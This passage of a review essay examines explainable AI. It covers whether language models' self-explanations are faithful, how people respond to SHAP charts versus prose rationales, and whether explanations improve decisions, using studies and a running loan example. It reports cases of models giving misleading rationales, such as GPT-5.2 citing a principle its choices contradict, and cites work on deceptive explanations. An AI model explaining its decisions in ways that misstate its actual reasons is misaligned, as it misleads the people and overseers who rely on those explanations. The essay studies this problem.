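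Mayne and colleagues used cases closer to high-risk decisions, such as heart disease, diabetes, income and employees leaving their jobs. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each case, they found a similar one in the same dataset, usually differing in no more than two features. Five other language models then predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation for the first.

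They report the normalized simulatability gain (NSG), which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if a predictor is right in 70% of cases without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 0.30. An explanation that makes predictions worse has a negative NSG.

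The explanations helped for all 18 models, with an NSG between 0.11 and 0.37, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Larger models did better within some families, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. The benefit also depended on the subject, with an average NSG of 0.43 for diabetes but only 0.06 for moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

To test whether models have special knowledge of their own decisions, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The original explanations were slightly better, with an NSG of 0.36 for the GPT-5 family compared with 0.32 for the replacements. The difference is evidence of some self-knowledge, but most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply.

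Some explanations were badly misleading. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although the stated principle would have led a reader to expect the opposite.

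This example, which looks like a hidden preference based on gender, was not typical. In the income data, explanations were more often misleading when the two people differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race and age had little effect. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant features. Random variation in the models' answers also made perfect prediction impossible, but it accounted for less than half of the shortfall in the two models the researchers examined.

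A lender could find that self-explanations usually help people predict its model and still send an applicant a misleading one, so the average gain offers that applicant limited reassurance.

### Consistent answers and faithful explanations

Parcalabescu and Frank object that tests like these measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's explanations and answers fit together, rather than faithfulness. Faithfulness concerns the process inside the model, but the tests only compare its outputs. A faithful model should be self-consistent, but a model could also pass the tests without being faithful if one process produced the answer and another produced a matching explanation.

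In one common test, researchers give the model a hint and, if the hint changes its answer, check whether its explanation mentions the hint. An omission is not necessarily evidence of concealment, because the model may not have recognised the hint as an influence. In another test, researchers insert a mistake into the model's step-by-step reasoning and check whether the final answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may have ignored its reasoning, or the question may have been easy enough to answer without any.

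Parcalabescu and Frank ran the tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks. The results differed widely, which suggests that the tests do not all measure the same property. They also introduced CC-SHAP, which compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. If "long loan" contributed most to the refusal but "low balance" contributed most to the explanation, the score would be low. This comes closer to how the model processes its input, but Parcalabescu and Frank still call it a measure of self-consistency.

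Mayne and colleagues use a more practical definition, in which an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Their test also compares outputs, so the same objection applies. It is less serious for an applicant deciding whether to ask for a shorter loan, who only needs the rationale to match what the model would do with her new application. It is more serious for a lender that wants to rely on the stated reasons for unusual applicants, because consistency on tested cases does not guarantee that the model will use the same reasons on the next one.

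## Which form people understand, prefer and accept

An applicant who receives a refusal letter cannot run any of these tests, and most loan officers would not have time to. They have to judge an explanation by how clear and convincing it seems. Several studies have compared people's responses to scores, charts and prose. Nearly all asked for ratings, but only a few measured whether people understood the explanation or followed the advice.

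### Seven kinds of explanation in a quiz

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) reports the broadest comparison, with 286 online workers. Participants answered 14 multiple-choice questions about imaginary people, such as what someone would prefer or do next. A virtual assistant suggested an answer to each question and was wrong on five. Each participant saw either one kind of explanation throughout or none.

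Afterwards, participants rated 30 statements such as "I understood the agent's reasoning" from 1 to 7, so totals could range from 30 to 210.

| Explanation | What participants saw | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | the second-likeliest answer, and what would have to change to produce it | 177 |
| Similar cases | three earlier scenarios with their answers | 172 |
| Language | a sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 |
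| Feature importance | a relevance score for each feature | 167 |
| Expert votes | a sentence giving the percentage of experts who chose each answer | 166 |
| Decision tree | a flow chart with three true-or-false checks | 164 |
| None | only the suggested answer | 158 |
| Probability scores | a table with a probability for each answer | 145 |

The probability table scored significantly lower than every other kind of explanation. Its average was also below that of no explanation, though Silva and colleagues do not report this difference as significant. Only the counterfactuals scored significantly higher than no explanation. Language, the form closest to a rationale, and feature importance, the form closest to a SHAP chart, were just three points apart.

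The expert votes contained the same kind of numbers as the probability table but scored 21 points higher. This may be because people disliked the table more than the numbers in it, or because they find it easier to imagine experts voting than to interpret a model's probability.

Despite these ratings, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to how much people trusted the assistant, how many questions they got right, or how often they accepted its right or wrong suggestions. People who gave higher ratings answered slightly more questions correctly (a correlation of 0.15). With about 36 people per condition, the experiment could have missed moderate effects.

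The assistant also had no model behind it. The researchers wrote all the explanations, including those supporting wrong suggestions. Participants who agreed that they could follow the assistant's decision-making process were rating a process that did not exist, so the totals measure how plausible the explanations seemed. The quiz had no serious consequences, and a loan officer who has to compare a probability with a limit of 0.40 may find it more useful than the participants did.

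### Adding prose to a SHAP chart

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) measured whether clinicians accepted the advice of a decision-support system. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had experience of prescribing blood products before surgery. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing the system's output. They used three versions of the system, with six cases for each, and the order of the versions varied.

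One version gave only the result, another added a SHAP chart, and the fullest also added a clinical interpretation in prose. The study measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which ranges from 0 (keeping one's own answer) to 1 (adopting the system's answer).

| Doctors | Result only | Result and SHAP chart | Result, SHAP chart and prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents (in specialist training) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
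| Fellows (in advanced training) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Faculty (senior doctors) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

The differences between versions were significant for residents and faculty but not for fellows. The senior doctors were the most cautious when they saw only the result, but with the chart and prose they changed their decisions as much as the residents did. The effect also varied by department. Emergency doctors rose from 0.43 with the result alone to 0.83 with the fullest version, while doctors in surgical departments rose from 0.48 to 0.58, which was not significant.

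The doctors also liked the fullest version best, rating the three versions 60, 69 and 73 on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100. The fullest version had the most to read, but they did not find it more complicated. Their agreement that the system was unnecessarily complex was just under 2 out of 5 for all three.

The version with prose kept the SHAP chart, so the study shows the effect of adding prose to the chart, not of replacing the chart. A clinical interpretation can also contain medical information that a chart lacks. The doctors may have responded to this information, to the wording, or simply to having more material supporting the advice.

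A higher weight of advice also doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Suppose a loan officer puts an applicant's risk at 0.40 and then sees the model's score of 0.70. If she moved as far as the residents did, she would settle on 0.55 with the score alone and on 0.62 with the chart and prose. Whether the extra movement improves her estimate depends on the applicant. Among people with a score of 0.70, those who had just bought a car were much less likely to default than the others.

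| Applicant | Default rate | Error with the score alone | Error with chart and prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has just bought a car | 0.30 | 0.25 too high | 0.32 too high |
| Has not | 0.87 | 0.32 too low | 0.25 too low |

The weight of advice would be the same for both applicants. The explanation would improve the officer's decisions only if it moved her further toward the advice for the applicant who has not bought a car than for the one who has.

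*Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support* also found that clinicians preferred prose to technical SHAP output. They rated the clarity of the explanations 8.09 on average in a system with plain-language narratives and 6.39 in one with raw SHAP data. But the study compared whole systems, and the one with narratives also adapted to emotion, so the difference cannot be attributed to the prose alone.

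### Data stories about house prices

Laypeople gave similar ratings in a larger survey. *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (Chao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP plots with "data stories" about a model that predicted house prices in Boston. Each story began with the prediction and a question from the reader, continued with the SHAP results, and ended with the three most important features and a conclusion written by a language model. The stories also included SHAP plots, as in the study of doctors.

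Of the survey's 379 valid questionnaires, 188 were about why the model had not predicted a different price, and 191 were about what it would predict if some features changed. Every respondent rated both a story and the plots. The table shows how many agreed or strongly agreed with each statement.

| Statement | "Why not?": story / plots | "What if?": story / plots |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is easy to understand | 76% / 66% | 74% / 67% |
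| It fits the real world and common sense | 84% / 74% | 84% / 72% |
| It is useful for answering the question | 86% / 79% | 85% / 76% |
| It does not reveal the model's internal details | 59% / 69% | 57% / 62% |

The 76% and 74% are the shares of people who agreed that the stories were easy to understand, although the paper's abstract presents them as the shares who found the stories more comprehensible. About two thirds of participants also agreed that the plots were easy to understand. The average difference in ease was only about 0.15 on the five-point scale, a statistically significant gap that few readers would notice.

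The survey did not test whether anyone had understood the model. Two thirds is a high share for the plots alone, given that Chromik and colleagues' participants did barely better than chance at predicting a loan model's output from its SHAP values. The stories were not especially readable, since the examples Chao and colleagues print still contain variable names such as "rm" and "lstat". Stories in everyday words might have had a bigger advantage.

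### The same numbers as a chart and as text

In these studies, people who read prose also received more material, so it is hard to tell whether they preferred the format or the content. Rago, Palfi and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024). They used QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, and tested 94 members of the public and 69 medical students.

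The researchers compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler method that changes one feature to a healthy baseline value, leaves the others alone and measures how much the prediction changes. In the loan case, Occlusion-1 would give the long loan +0.40 instead of SHAP's +0.275.

One fictional patient was a 65-year-old heavy smoker with indigestion, a poor appetite and difficulty swallowing. QCancer estimated her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.90%. According to the Occlusion-1 text, difficulty swallowing had increased this by 30.793 percentage points and her age by 28.743. Each figure correctly shows how her risk would change if only that feature changed, but the text's six figures add up to about 108 points, so someone who took them for shares of her risk would be badly confused.

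All participants saw SHAP charts for two patients. For two other patients, half the participants saw Occlusion-1 charts and half saw the same kind of information as text. They rated their understanding of each explanation from 0 to 10.

| Explanation | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Members of the public and students both found the Occlusion-1 text significantly clearer than the SHAP chart. When both explanations were charts, Occlusion-1, the simpler method, had no significant advantage. Members of the public also found the Occlusion-1 text significantly clearer than the Occlusion-1 chart, which is the best evidence in any of these studies that laypeople prefer text as a format. The students rated the two about equally.

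Text had no consistent effect on trust. Members of the public trusted the Occlusion-1 text more than the SHAP chart. The Occlusion-1 chart was the only explanation the students trusted significantly more than the SHAP chart.

Rago and colleagues also tested what people had understood. After each explanation, participants chose from four descriptions of what a feature's percentage meant, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The study reports the results as odds, which correspond to roughly these chances of a correct answer:

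| Method | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 32% | 24% |
| Occlusion-1 | 24% | 39% |

Only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than guessing, and the methods did not differ significantly. This is a poor result, because every Occlusion-1 explanation came with a definition that closely matched the correct answer, and participants had seen that definition on the previous page.

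Both groups did much better when they only had to name the most important feature: 72% of the public and 86% of the students got at least three out of four right. Many people could therefore find the main reason in an explanation without knowing what its number meant. An applicant in this position would know that her long loan counted against her, but could easily misjudge how much a shorter one would help.

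Rago and colleagues accept that the definition question may have been too hard. The test also does not show whether text improves understanding, because they combined the results for the Occlusion-1 charts and text, and because every chart came with written instructions for reading it.

Rago and colleagues did not include a text version of SHAP because they thought an accurate one would be too complicated for most people and a simplified one would not represent SHAP fairly. Narrated attributions simplify SHAP in this way. For example, "Your long loan added 27.5 percentage points" is easy for an applicant to read, but it omits the fact that the figure is an average over different orders of changing the features.

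The evidence is mixed on whether ratings predict what people do. In the study of 63 doctors, higher trust, satisfaction and usability ratings went with greater acceptance of the advice. But Rago and colleagues cite research by Nagendran and colleagues that found no correlation between how well people said they understood explanations and how much the explanations affected their behaviour.

### Convincing stories

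*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of understanding that used XAIstories, narratives that Martens and colleagues had GPT-4 write from SHAP values. The stories helped people summarise the AI's decisions more accurately than SHAP plots alone did, and more than 90% of the non-experts surveyed found them convincing.

Summarising a decision is a harder test than rating an explanation, but it gives prose explanations an advantage. The prompt for XAIstories required each story to end with a summary, so a reader could do well by repeating it. The applicant in the loan case could likewise repeat her rationale and still not know that a short loan would lower her risk to 0.30.

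The figure for convincingness is harder to interpret, because a story can be convincing but wrong. A loan officer would probably believe the XAIstory that described a tenant as a homeowner unless she checked it against the application.

Stories also don't need much content to convince people. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026), a news report on research published in *Nature Medicine*, people often judged vague or generic rationales to be more convincing. Chao and colleagues print a similarly vague conclusion that DeepSeek R1 generated for one of their stories. It claims that the analysis "resolves your doubt" by revealing how the prediction emerged from "conflicting feature influences", but does not name any of these features.

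### Narratives for fraud analysts in Singapore

Zhang and colleagues did their work at OCBC, a bank in Singapore that uses narratives in live investigations. To detect money mules, whose accounts criminals use to move the proceeds of fraud, the bank uses a model that scores customers on 280 features. TreeSHAP calculates the attributions, and a language model turns the ten largest into a short list of red flags, with a reason for each. Three full-time analysts used the system for a month.

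Early versions showed the analysts SHAP waterfall charts beside the score. The analysts found the charts slow to read, partly because they had to know how the bank defined each feature. They found the narratives quicker to read, and said they could now judge whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation. One comment was that the narratives drew attention to "non-financial red flags that we may not typically monitor".

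This encouraging feedback comes from analysts who do the job every day, but Zhang and colleagues collected it in feedback sessions, without controlled measurement, and report no timings. The analysts also saw the charts in early versions and the narratives in later ones, so they may have become faster partly through practice.

Some of the narrative's benefit probably came from clearer feature names. In the example, the chart's label was "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum", while the narrative described "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline". The bank could have put a plain description on the chart too, and without a test of such a chart, we can't know how much the prose itself added.

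In the deployment, the yield, meaning the share of reviewed alerts that turned out to be real mule accounts, was 61% under the bank's old rules and 89% with the new system. This mainly compares the new model with the rules, so it is not evidence that narratives work better than charts. Analysts also help decide which alerts count as real, so if a narrative persuaded them to confirm a doubtful case, the yield would rise even though the alert was no better.

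The narratives were not always accurate. Before choosing a language model, the bank had independent evaluators score the output of three models on 20 confirmed cases. The chosen model got 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 2.90 for completeness. Errors across the three models included SHAP values ten times too large. The bank responded with stricter prompts and regular checks by staff. Analysts would have trouble spotting such errors without checking every figure against the chart, which would take up much of the time the narrative was supposed to save.

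### Shared preferences and differences in expertise

In these studies, people most consistently preferred a SHAP chart with prose to the chart alone. Doctors and laypeople both rated the combination higher, and the analysts in Singapore preferred narratives to the charts they had used before. How much prose people want, and what they want it to explain, varies more with their expertise.

*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) compared five laypeople with two doctors. Participants saw SHAP charts for a model that estimated the risk of liver disease from blood tests. They saw the charts in three forms: alone, with a general explanation from ChatGPT, and with a contextual one. For the contextual version, ChatGPT also received descriptions of each feature and the model's purpose, and instructions to write for a general reader. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 5.

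| Explanation | Laypeople | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart and general text | 2.64 | 3.90 |
| Chart and contextual text | 3.28 | 4.20 |

The contextual text explained, for example, that AST is an enzyme found in the liver and that this patient's level was much higher than normal. Laypeople considered such background essential, and some also valued reading it in their own language. The doctors, who already knew what the tests meant, saw little difference between the two texts and wanted something short and focused.

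The averages come from only seven participants, so they are rough. But even with the best text, the laypeople rated their understanding only about as highly as the doctors did with the chart alone. A lender might see a similar gap between an applicant who has never heard of a default model and an officer who uses one every day.

Professionals and laypeople may also differ in which explanations they prefer. Most of the heart specialists interviewed by Haas and colleagues ranked SHAP above counterfactuals, and the clinicians in Brown and colleagues' survey rated attributions higher too. In Silva and colleagues' quiz, counterfactuals had the highest average, ten points above feature importance. A clinician can compare SHAP's bars with what she knows about a disease, while someone without that knowledge may find it easier to learn what would change the answer. But the tasks were so different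 that expertise may not be the only reason the results differed.

Expertise does not explain every difference between doctors. In the *npj Digital Medicine* study, emergency doctors' average weight of advice rose from 0.43 to 0.69 when they saw the SHAP chart, before they saw any prose. But in the study by Bergomi and colleagues, emergency doctors chose SHAP much less often than infectious-disease specialists did. A hospital would therefore do better to test an explanation on its own staff than to choose one by specialty.

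Laypeople do not always prefer text. Rago and colleagues cite a study by Szymanski and colleagues in which lay users preferred visual explanations to text but misinterpreted the visual ones more often. They also cite a study by Schmude and colleagues in which people understood written explanations less well than dialogues and interactive explanations, and liked them less. A loan applicant who can ask what would happen with a shorter loan may learn more than one who receives a well-written letter.

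According to the review *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, health professionals preferred simple bar charts with features ordered by contribution, and risks given as whole percentages. They were confused by decimals, negative values and totals other than 100%, all of which appear in the SHAP chart in the loan case.

Rounding the bars to whole percentage points would give 28, 23 and −10, which add up to 41 instead of 40. The chart needs the minus sign to show that the clean credit history lowered the risk. In prose, the lender can instead write that the clean history lowered the estimate by 10 points.

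## Whether explanations improve decisions

A loan officer who finds a rationale convincing will probably follow the model more often, as the senior doctors did when they saw a SHAP chart with a written explanation. Whether her decisions improve depends on how often the extra advice she follows is right.

Suppose an officer reviews 100 applications, and the model's advice is correct for 70 and wrong for 30. She can only approve or refuse, so she decides correctly whenever she follows correct advice or rejects wrong advice.

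| What the officer sees | Right advice she follows | Wrong advice she rejects | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 56 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 71 |
| Advice with a persuasive rationale | 62 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 71 |
| Advice with an informative rationale | 62 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 83 |

With the persuasive rationale, she accepts six more pieces of correct advice and six more of incorrect advice, so she gains nothing. The informative rationale leads her to accept more of the correct advice and less of the incorrect advice.

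If a rationale instead raised both of her acceptance rates by 10 percentage points, she would make 75 correct decisions, because there is more right advice than wrong. When both rates rise by x percentage points and a share p of the advice is right, her accuracy changes by:

px − (1 − p)x = (2p − 1)x

That is 4 points when p = 0.7 and x = 10, and zero when p = 0.5, however persuasive the rationale is. For people who only review the cases a model is unsure about, like the fraud analysts in Jesus and colleagues' experiment, p may be close to 0.5.

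### Neutral and persuasive narratives

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prose explanations improve decisions and whether their tone matters. Half of the 320 online participants predicted whether students would pass a secondary-school class, and the other half predicted whether people in American census data earned more than a certain amount. After six practice cases, each participant judged 20 people using a table of each person's details and an AI's prediction, and learned after each answer whether it was right.

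GPT-4o made the predictions and wrote the narratives, so the narratives were self-explanations, and the prediction came before the reasons. Depending on the prompt, its accuracy was about 67% to 69% for the students and 72% to 76% for the census cases. Participants saw either the prediction alone or the prediction with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive narrative. To discourage people from skipping the text, it appeared word by word, and the answer buttons appeared only once it was complete.

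Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected persuasive narratives to increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Reliance on the AI did differ (p = 0.03), but it did not rise steadily with persuasiveness. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral narrative than with the prediction alone. The increase for mildly persuasive narratives narrowly missed significance, and reliance fell with the extremely persuasive ones, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put people off.

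Marusich and colleagues looked separately at right and wrong predictions to find out why extra reliance had not improved accuracy. In every condition, people followed the AI more often when it was right. But the narratives raised reliance on wrong predictions about as much as on right ones, and in some cases more. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

The experiment could also have missed a small benefit. If an AI is right 70% of the time, and people follow both its correct and its incorrect advice five percentage points more often, their accuracy would rise by only two points. That would be hard to distinguish from chance with 80 people per display and 20 decisions each.

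Persuasive narratives may have had other drawbacks. Eighty people saw each display. The number who were more accurate than the AI was 24 with the prediction alone, 25 with a neutral narrative, 18 with a mildly persuasive narrative and 19 with an extremely persuasive one. These differences were not significant. People who saw extremely persuasive narratives also took much longer to answer, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared. The measured times therefore leave out most of the reading, which would also take up a loan officer's time.

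All the narratives were honest arguments for the AI's prediction. Deceptive explanations could do more damage. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

### Helpful explanations for wrong answers

An honest explanation can also make an AI's mistake harder to notice. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), 136 people judged whether an AI had answered reading-comprehension questions correctly. Each person saw eight questions with a source passage of up to 175 words, and half of the AI's answers were wrong. Some people saw highlighted words, some a written explanation, and others no explanation.

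In one example, the question was which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The passage gives the title as Khagan, but the AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The highlighted words included "posthumously declared", which seems relevant because the passage also describes him as the dynasty's posthumously declared founder.

| AI's answer | Participants accepted it | Participants rejected it |
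|---|---|---|
| Right | 515 | 29 |
| Wrong | 261 | 283 |

People accepted almost half of the wrong answers, although they had the passage in front of them and could earn a bonus for getting all eight judgements right. No type of explanation made a significant difference. People made 81 correct judgements out of 120 with explanations from ChatGPT, 92 with explanations written by other people and 87 with none. Each condition had only about 15 people, so the study could have missed moderate differences.

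Participants who found the explanations more helpful did worse (a correlation of −0.26), as did those who trusted the AI more (−0.38). Part of this comes from the study's design, because half the AI's answers were wrong, which made distrust a better strategy than it would be if most were right. The mistakes may also have influenced the ratings, since someone who had accepted a wrong answer would naturally think the explanation supporting it was helpful.

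Pafla and colleagues call this the dilemma of AI errors, meaning that the qualities that make an explanation helpful when the AI is right can lead people to accept its answer when it is wrong. Integrated Gradients, the attribution method Brown and colleagues used with clinicians, got the lowest helpfulness ratings in their study, but people who saw it made 97 correct judgements out of 120, more than any other group. Pafla and colleagues speculate that its less helpful highlights made people check the passage more carefully. The evidence for this is thin, because people who answered the same questions without highlights made 95 correct judgements.

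*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence. People tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were when they read the model's default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

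The researchers then changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence. This brought people's confidence closer to the model's and helped them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It is one of the clearer cases of a better explanation helping readers, although they were judging answers to test questions rather than making high-risk decisions.

A lender could apply the same idea by describing a score just above 0.40 as a narrow refusal and a score of 0.90 as a clear one in its rationales. The wording would be accurate only if the scores were, so "narrowly above our limit" would still be wrong for applicants whose score of 0.45 overstated their risk.

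### Placebo narratives and corrupted data

An explanation may make people more confident because of its content or simply because it is present. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tried to separate these effects, but their judges were language models rather than people, and the task was forecasting a household's electricity use. Their results suggest what to test with loan officers but are not evidence of how loan officers behave.

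An XGBoost model forecast a French household's weekly consumption from its use in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the SHAP values into narratives, using a method that had scored highly for quality in earlier work. The two language models then made 2,730 judgements in five tasks. The table shows how often they were right with the SHAP values alone or with other data, and how often they were right when they also had the narrative.

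| Task | Without narrative | With narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, in the placebo experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes with a new input | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five other weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Judge reliability: normal data | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Judge reliability: corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

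None of the differences in the first four rows was significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful gain. This is especially true in the fourth row, where the narrative could have done anything from lowering the odds of a right answer by a quarter to more than quadrupling them.

In the placebo experiment, some judgements came with a narrative about a different week. In the loan case, this would be like giving the officer a rationale about another applicant's short loan and blemished credit history. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. The increase with the right narrative was significant (p = 0.002), while the increase with the wrong one just missed significance (p = 0.051). Confidence did not differ significantly between the two narratives.

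This suggests that much of the extra confidence came from the presence of text, although all the changes were small. Lukassen and colleagues propose that fluent prose signals credibility. They compare their result with a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues on how people respond to reasons that contain no information. The comparison is tentative because a language model's confidence rating may have a different cause from a person's.

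The reliability task used corrupted data in which past consumption was too low in the cold season and too high in the warm season. The forecasting model was run again on this data, and new SHAP values were calculated. The narratives described these values accurately but presented the strange data as if they made sense, and the judges recognised only half as many of the corrupted cases as before.

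The narratives made the judges more likely to call a forecast reliable, whether or not it was corrupted. The judges called 98.3% of the normal cases reliable, up from 95.0%, and 85% of the corrupted ones, up from 70%. If normal and corrupted cases were equally common, the judges' overall accuracy would fall from 62.5% to 56.7%.

A rationale can be faithful to a model without revealing a fault in the model's data. In Allegheny County, a software fault turned some inputs into zeros, and a faithful rationale could have presented those zeros as facts about the family. Lukassen and colleagues think people might be even more susceptible to fluent text than the judges in their study were. But people may also have other information to check the text against, as the county's workers did.

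### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It used Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means the combination performed better.

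The meta-analysis "When combinations of humans and AI are useful" found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Showing an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to either result. The paper suggests that the field should pay less attention to these features and more to how people and AI divide the work.

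The relative ability of the people and the AI mattered much more. When the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). When people were better alone, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same study, on both of which the AI was equally accurate.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
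| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identify birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, a lender might improve decisions more by training its loan officers than by rewriting the rationales they see.

A newer analysis found a more favourable result for explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI, and will keep adding new ones. Across the 420 papers in the October 2026 version, people again did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation than in those where it did not (p = 0.002).

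This is not strong evidence that the explanations caused the gains. The analysis compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AI or more suitable tasks. The researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of comparisons, and describe the results as exploratory. They also excluded experiments with simple predictive models, so the finding has little bearing on SHAP charts for an ordinary default model.

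The most useful comparison for a lender is between advice with an explanation and the same advice without one. Pafla and colleagues cite a smaller meta-analysis that made this comparison. Only nine of hundreds of studies were suitable, and explanations did not significantly improve people's performance in those nine.

### When an explanation can help

Averages can hide cases in which explanations improved decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues at a public art festival, where people made better decisions about which mushrooms to pick when they were given explanations. Pafla and colleagues cite work by Morrison and colleagues in which causal explanations written by people reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

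The difference may depend on whether people can check the advice. According to Fok and Weld, explanations based on feature importance usually don't let people verify an AI's recommendation. If an explanation mentions a mushroom's shape, the picker may be able to compare it with what she sees. A loan officer can check that an applicant's balance is low, but not that the applicant will default.

The officer may still know why an applicant's balance is low, for example because the applicant bought a car. Among the 100 applicants with a score of 0.70, 9 of the 30 car buyers defaulted, compared with 61 of the other 70. A default costs 3 units, and a wrongly refused loan costs 2.

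| Officer's decision | Defaults | Wrongly refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all 100 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Approve the 30 car buyers | 9 | 9 | 45 |

An explanation could save the lender 15 units if it drew the officer's attention to the balance and prompted her to remember the car, but it would save nothing if it only made the refusal sound more convincing. Most of the experiments could not have detected this benefit, because participants had no information that the AI lacked.

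### Asking the model questions

If a fixed rationale cannot anticipate an officer's questions, a conversation might do better. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this on loan decisions with 306 online participants. Each participant first judged ten applicants alone, using 11 features such as income and loan amount. They could then revise each decision after seeing advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time.

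One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and a tool for testing changed applications. They did this in one of four ways:

- Dashboard: participants chose explanations from tabs.
- Scripted chat: they chose questions from a menu.
- Evaluative chat: the scripted chat also compared the model's reasons with the three features participants had considered most important.
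- GPT-4 chat: they could type any question and get an answer in prose.

| Average result | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Evaluative chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Gave up a wrong answer for right advice | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Total time in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

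Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059) because people with explanations corrected more of their mistakes but also abandoned more of their right answers (middle rows). All four groups with explanations were significantly worse than the advice-only group at keeping a right answer, and the GPT-4 group was also significantly worse than the dashboard group.

The evidence of benefit is strongest for the scripted chat. Its users had the highest accuracy and were the only ones who gave up wrong answers significantly more often than the advice-only group. A larger study might confirm a gain of a few points. The GPT-4 chat gave people more freedom and more fluent answers, but its users were the worst of the explanation groups at naming the features that influenced the model's output.

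He and colleagues suspect that the interfaces gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, as in Chromik and colleagues' lending study. Participants who felt they understood the AI better were more likely to over-rely on it. A lender could not have detected the problem from participants' ratings, because they rated the four interfaces about equally clear, complete, coherent and useful.

With the conversations, the GPT-4 group also took 40 minutes longer than the advice-only group, or about four minutes more per application. Part of the difference came from the study design, which required participants to look at more than one explanation each time. An officer who could skip explanations would spend less time but might also learn less.

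### Deciding first, warnings and opposing arguments

If the officer decides before she sees the model's advice, she has her own judgement to compare with it. The experiment by He and colleagues cannot show whether this helps, because every group decided first. It does show that deciding first is not enough to prevent over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people gave up 43% of their correct initial answers even in the advice-only group, and 89% with the GPT-4 chat.

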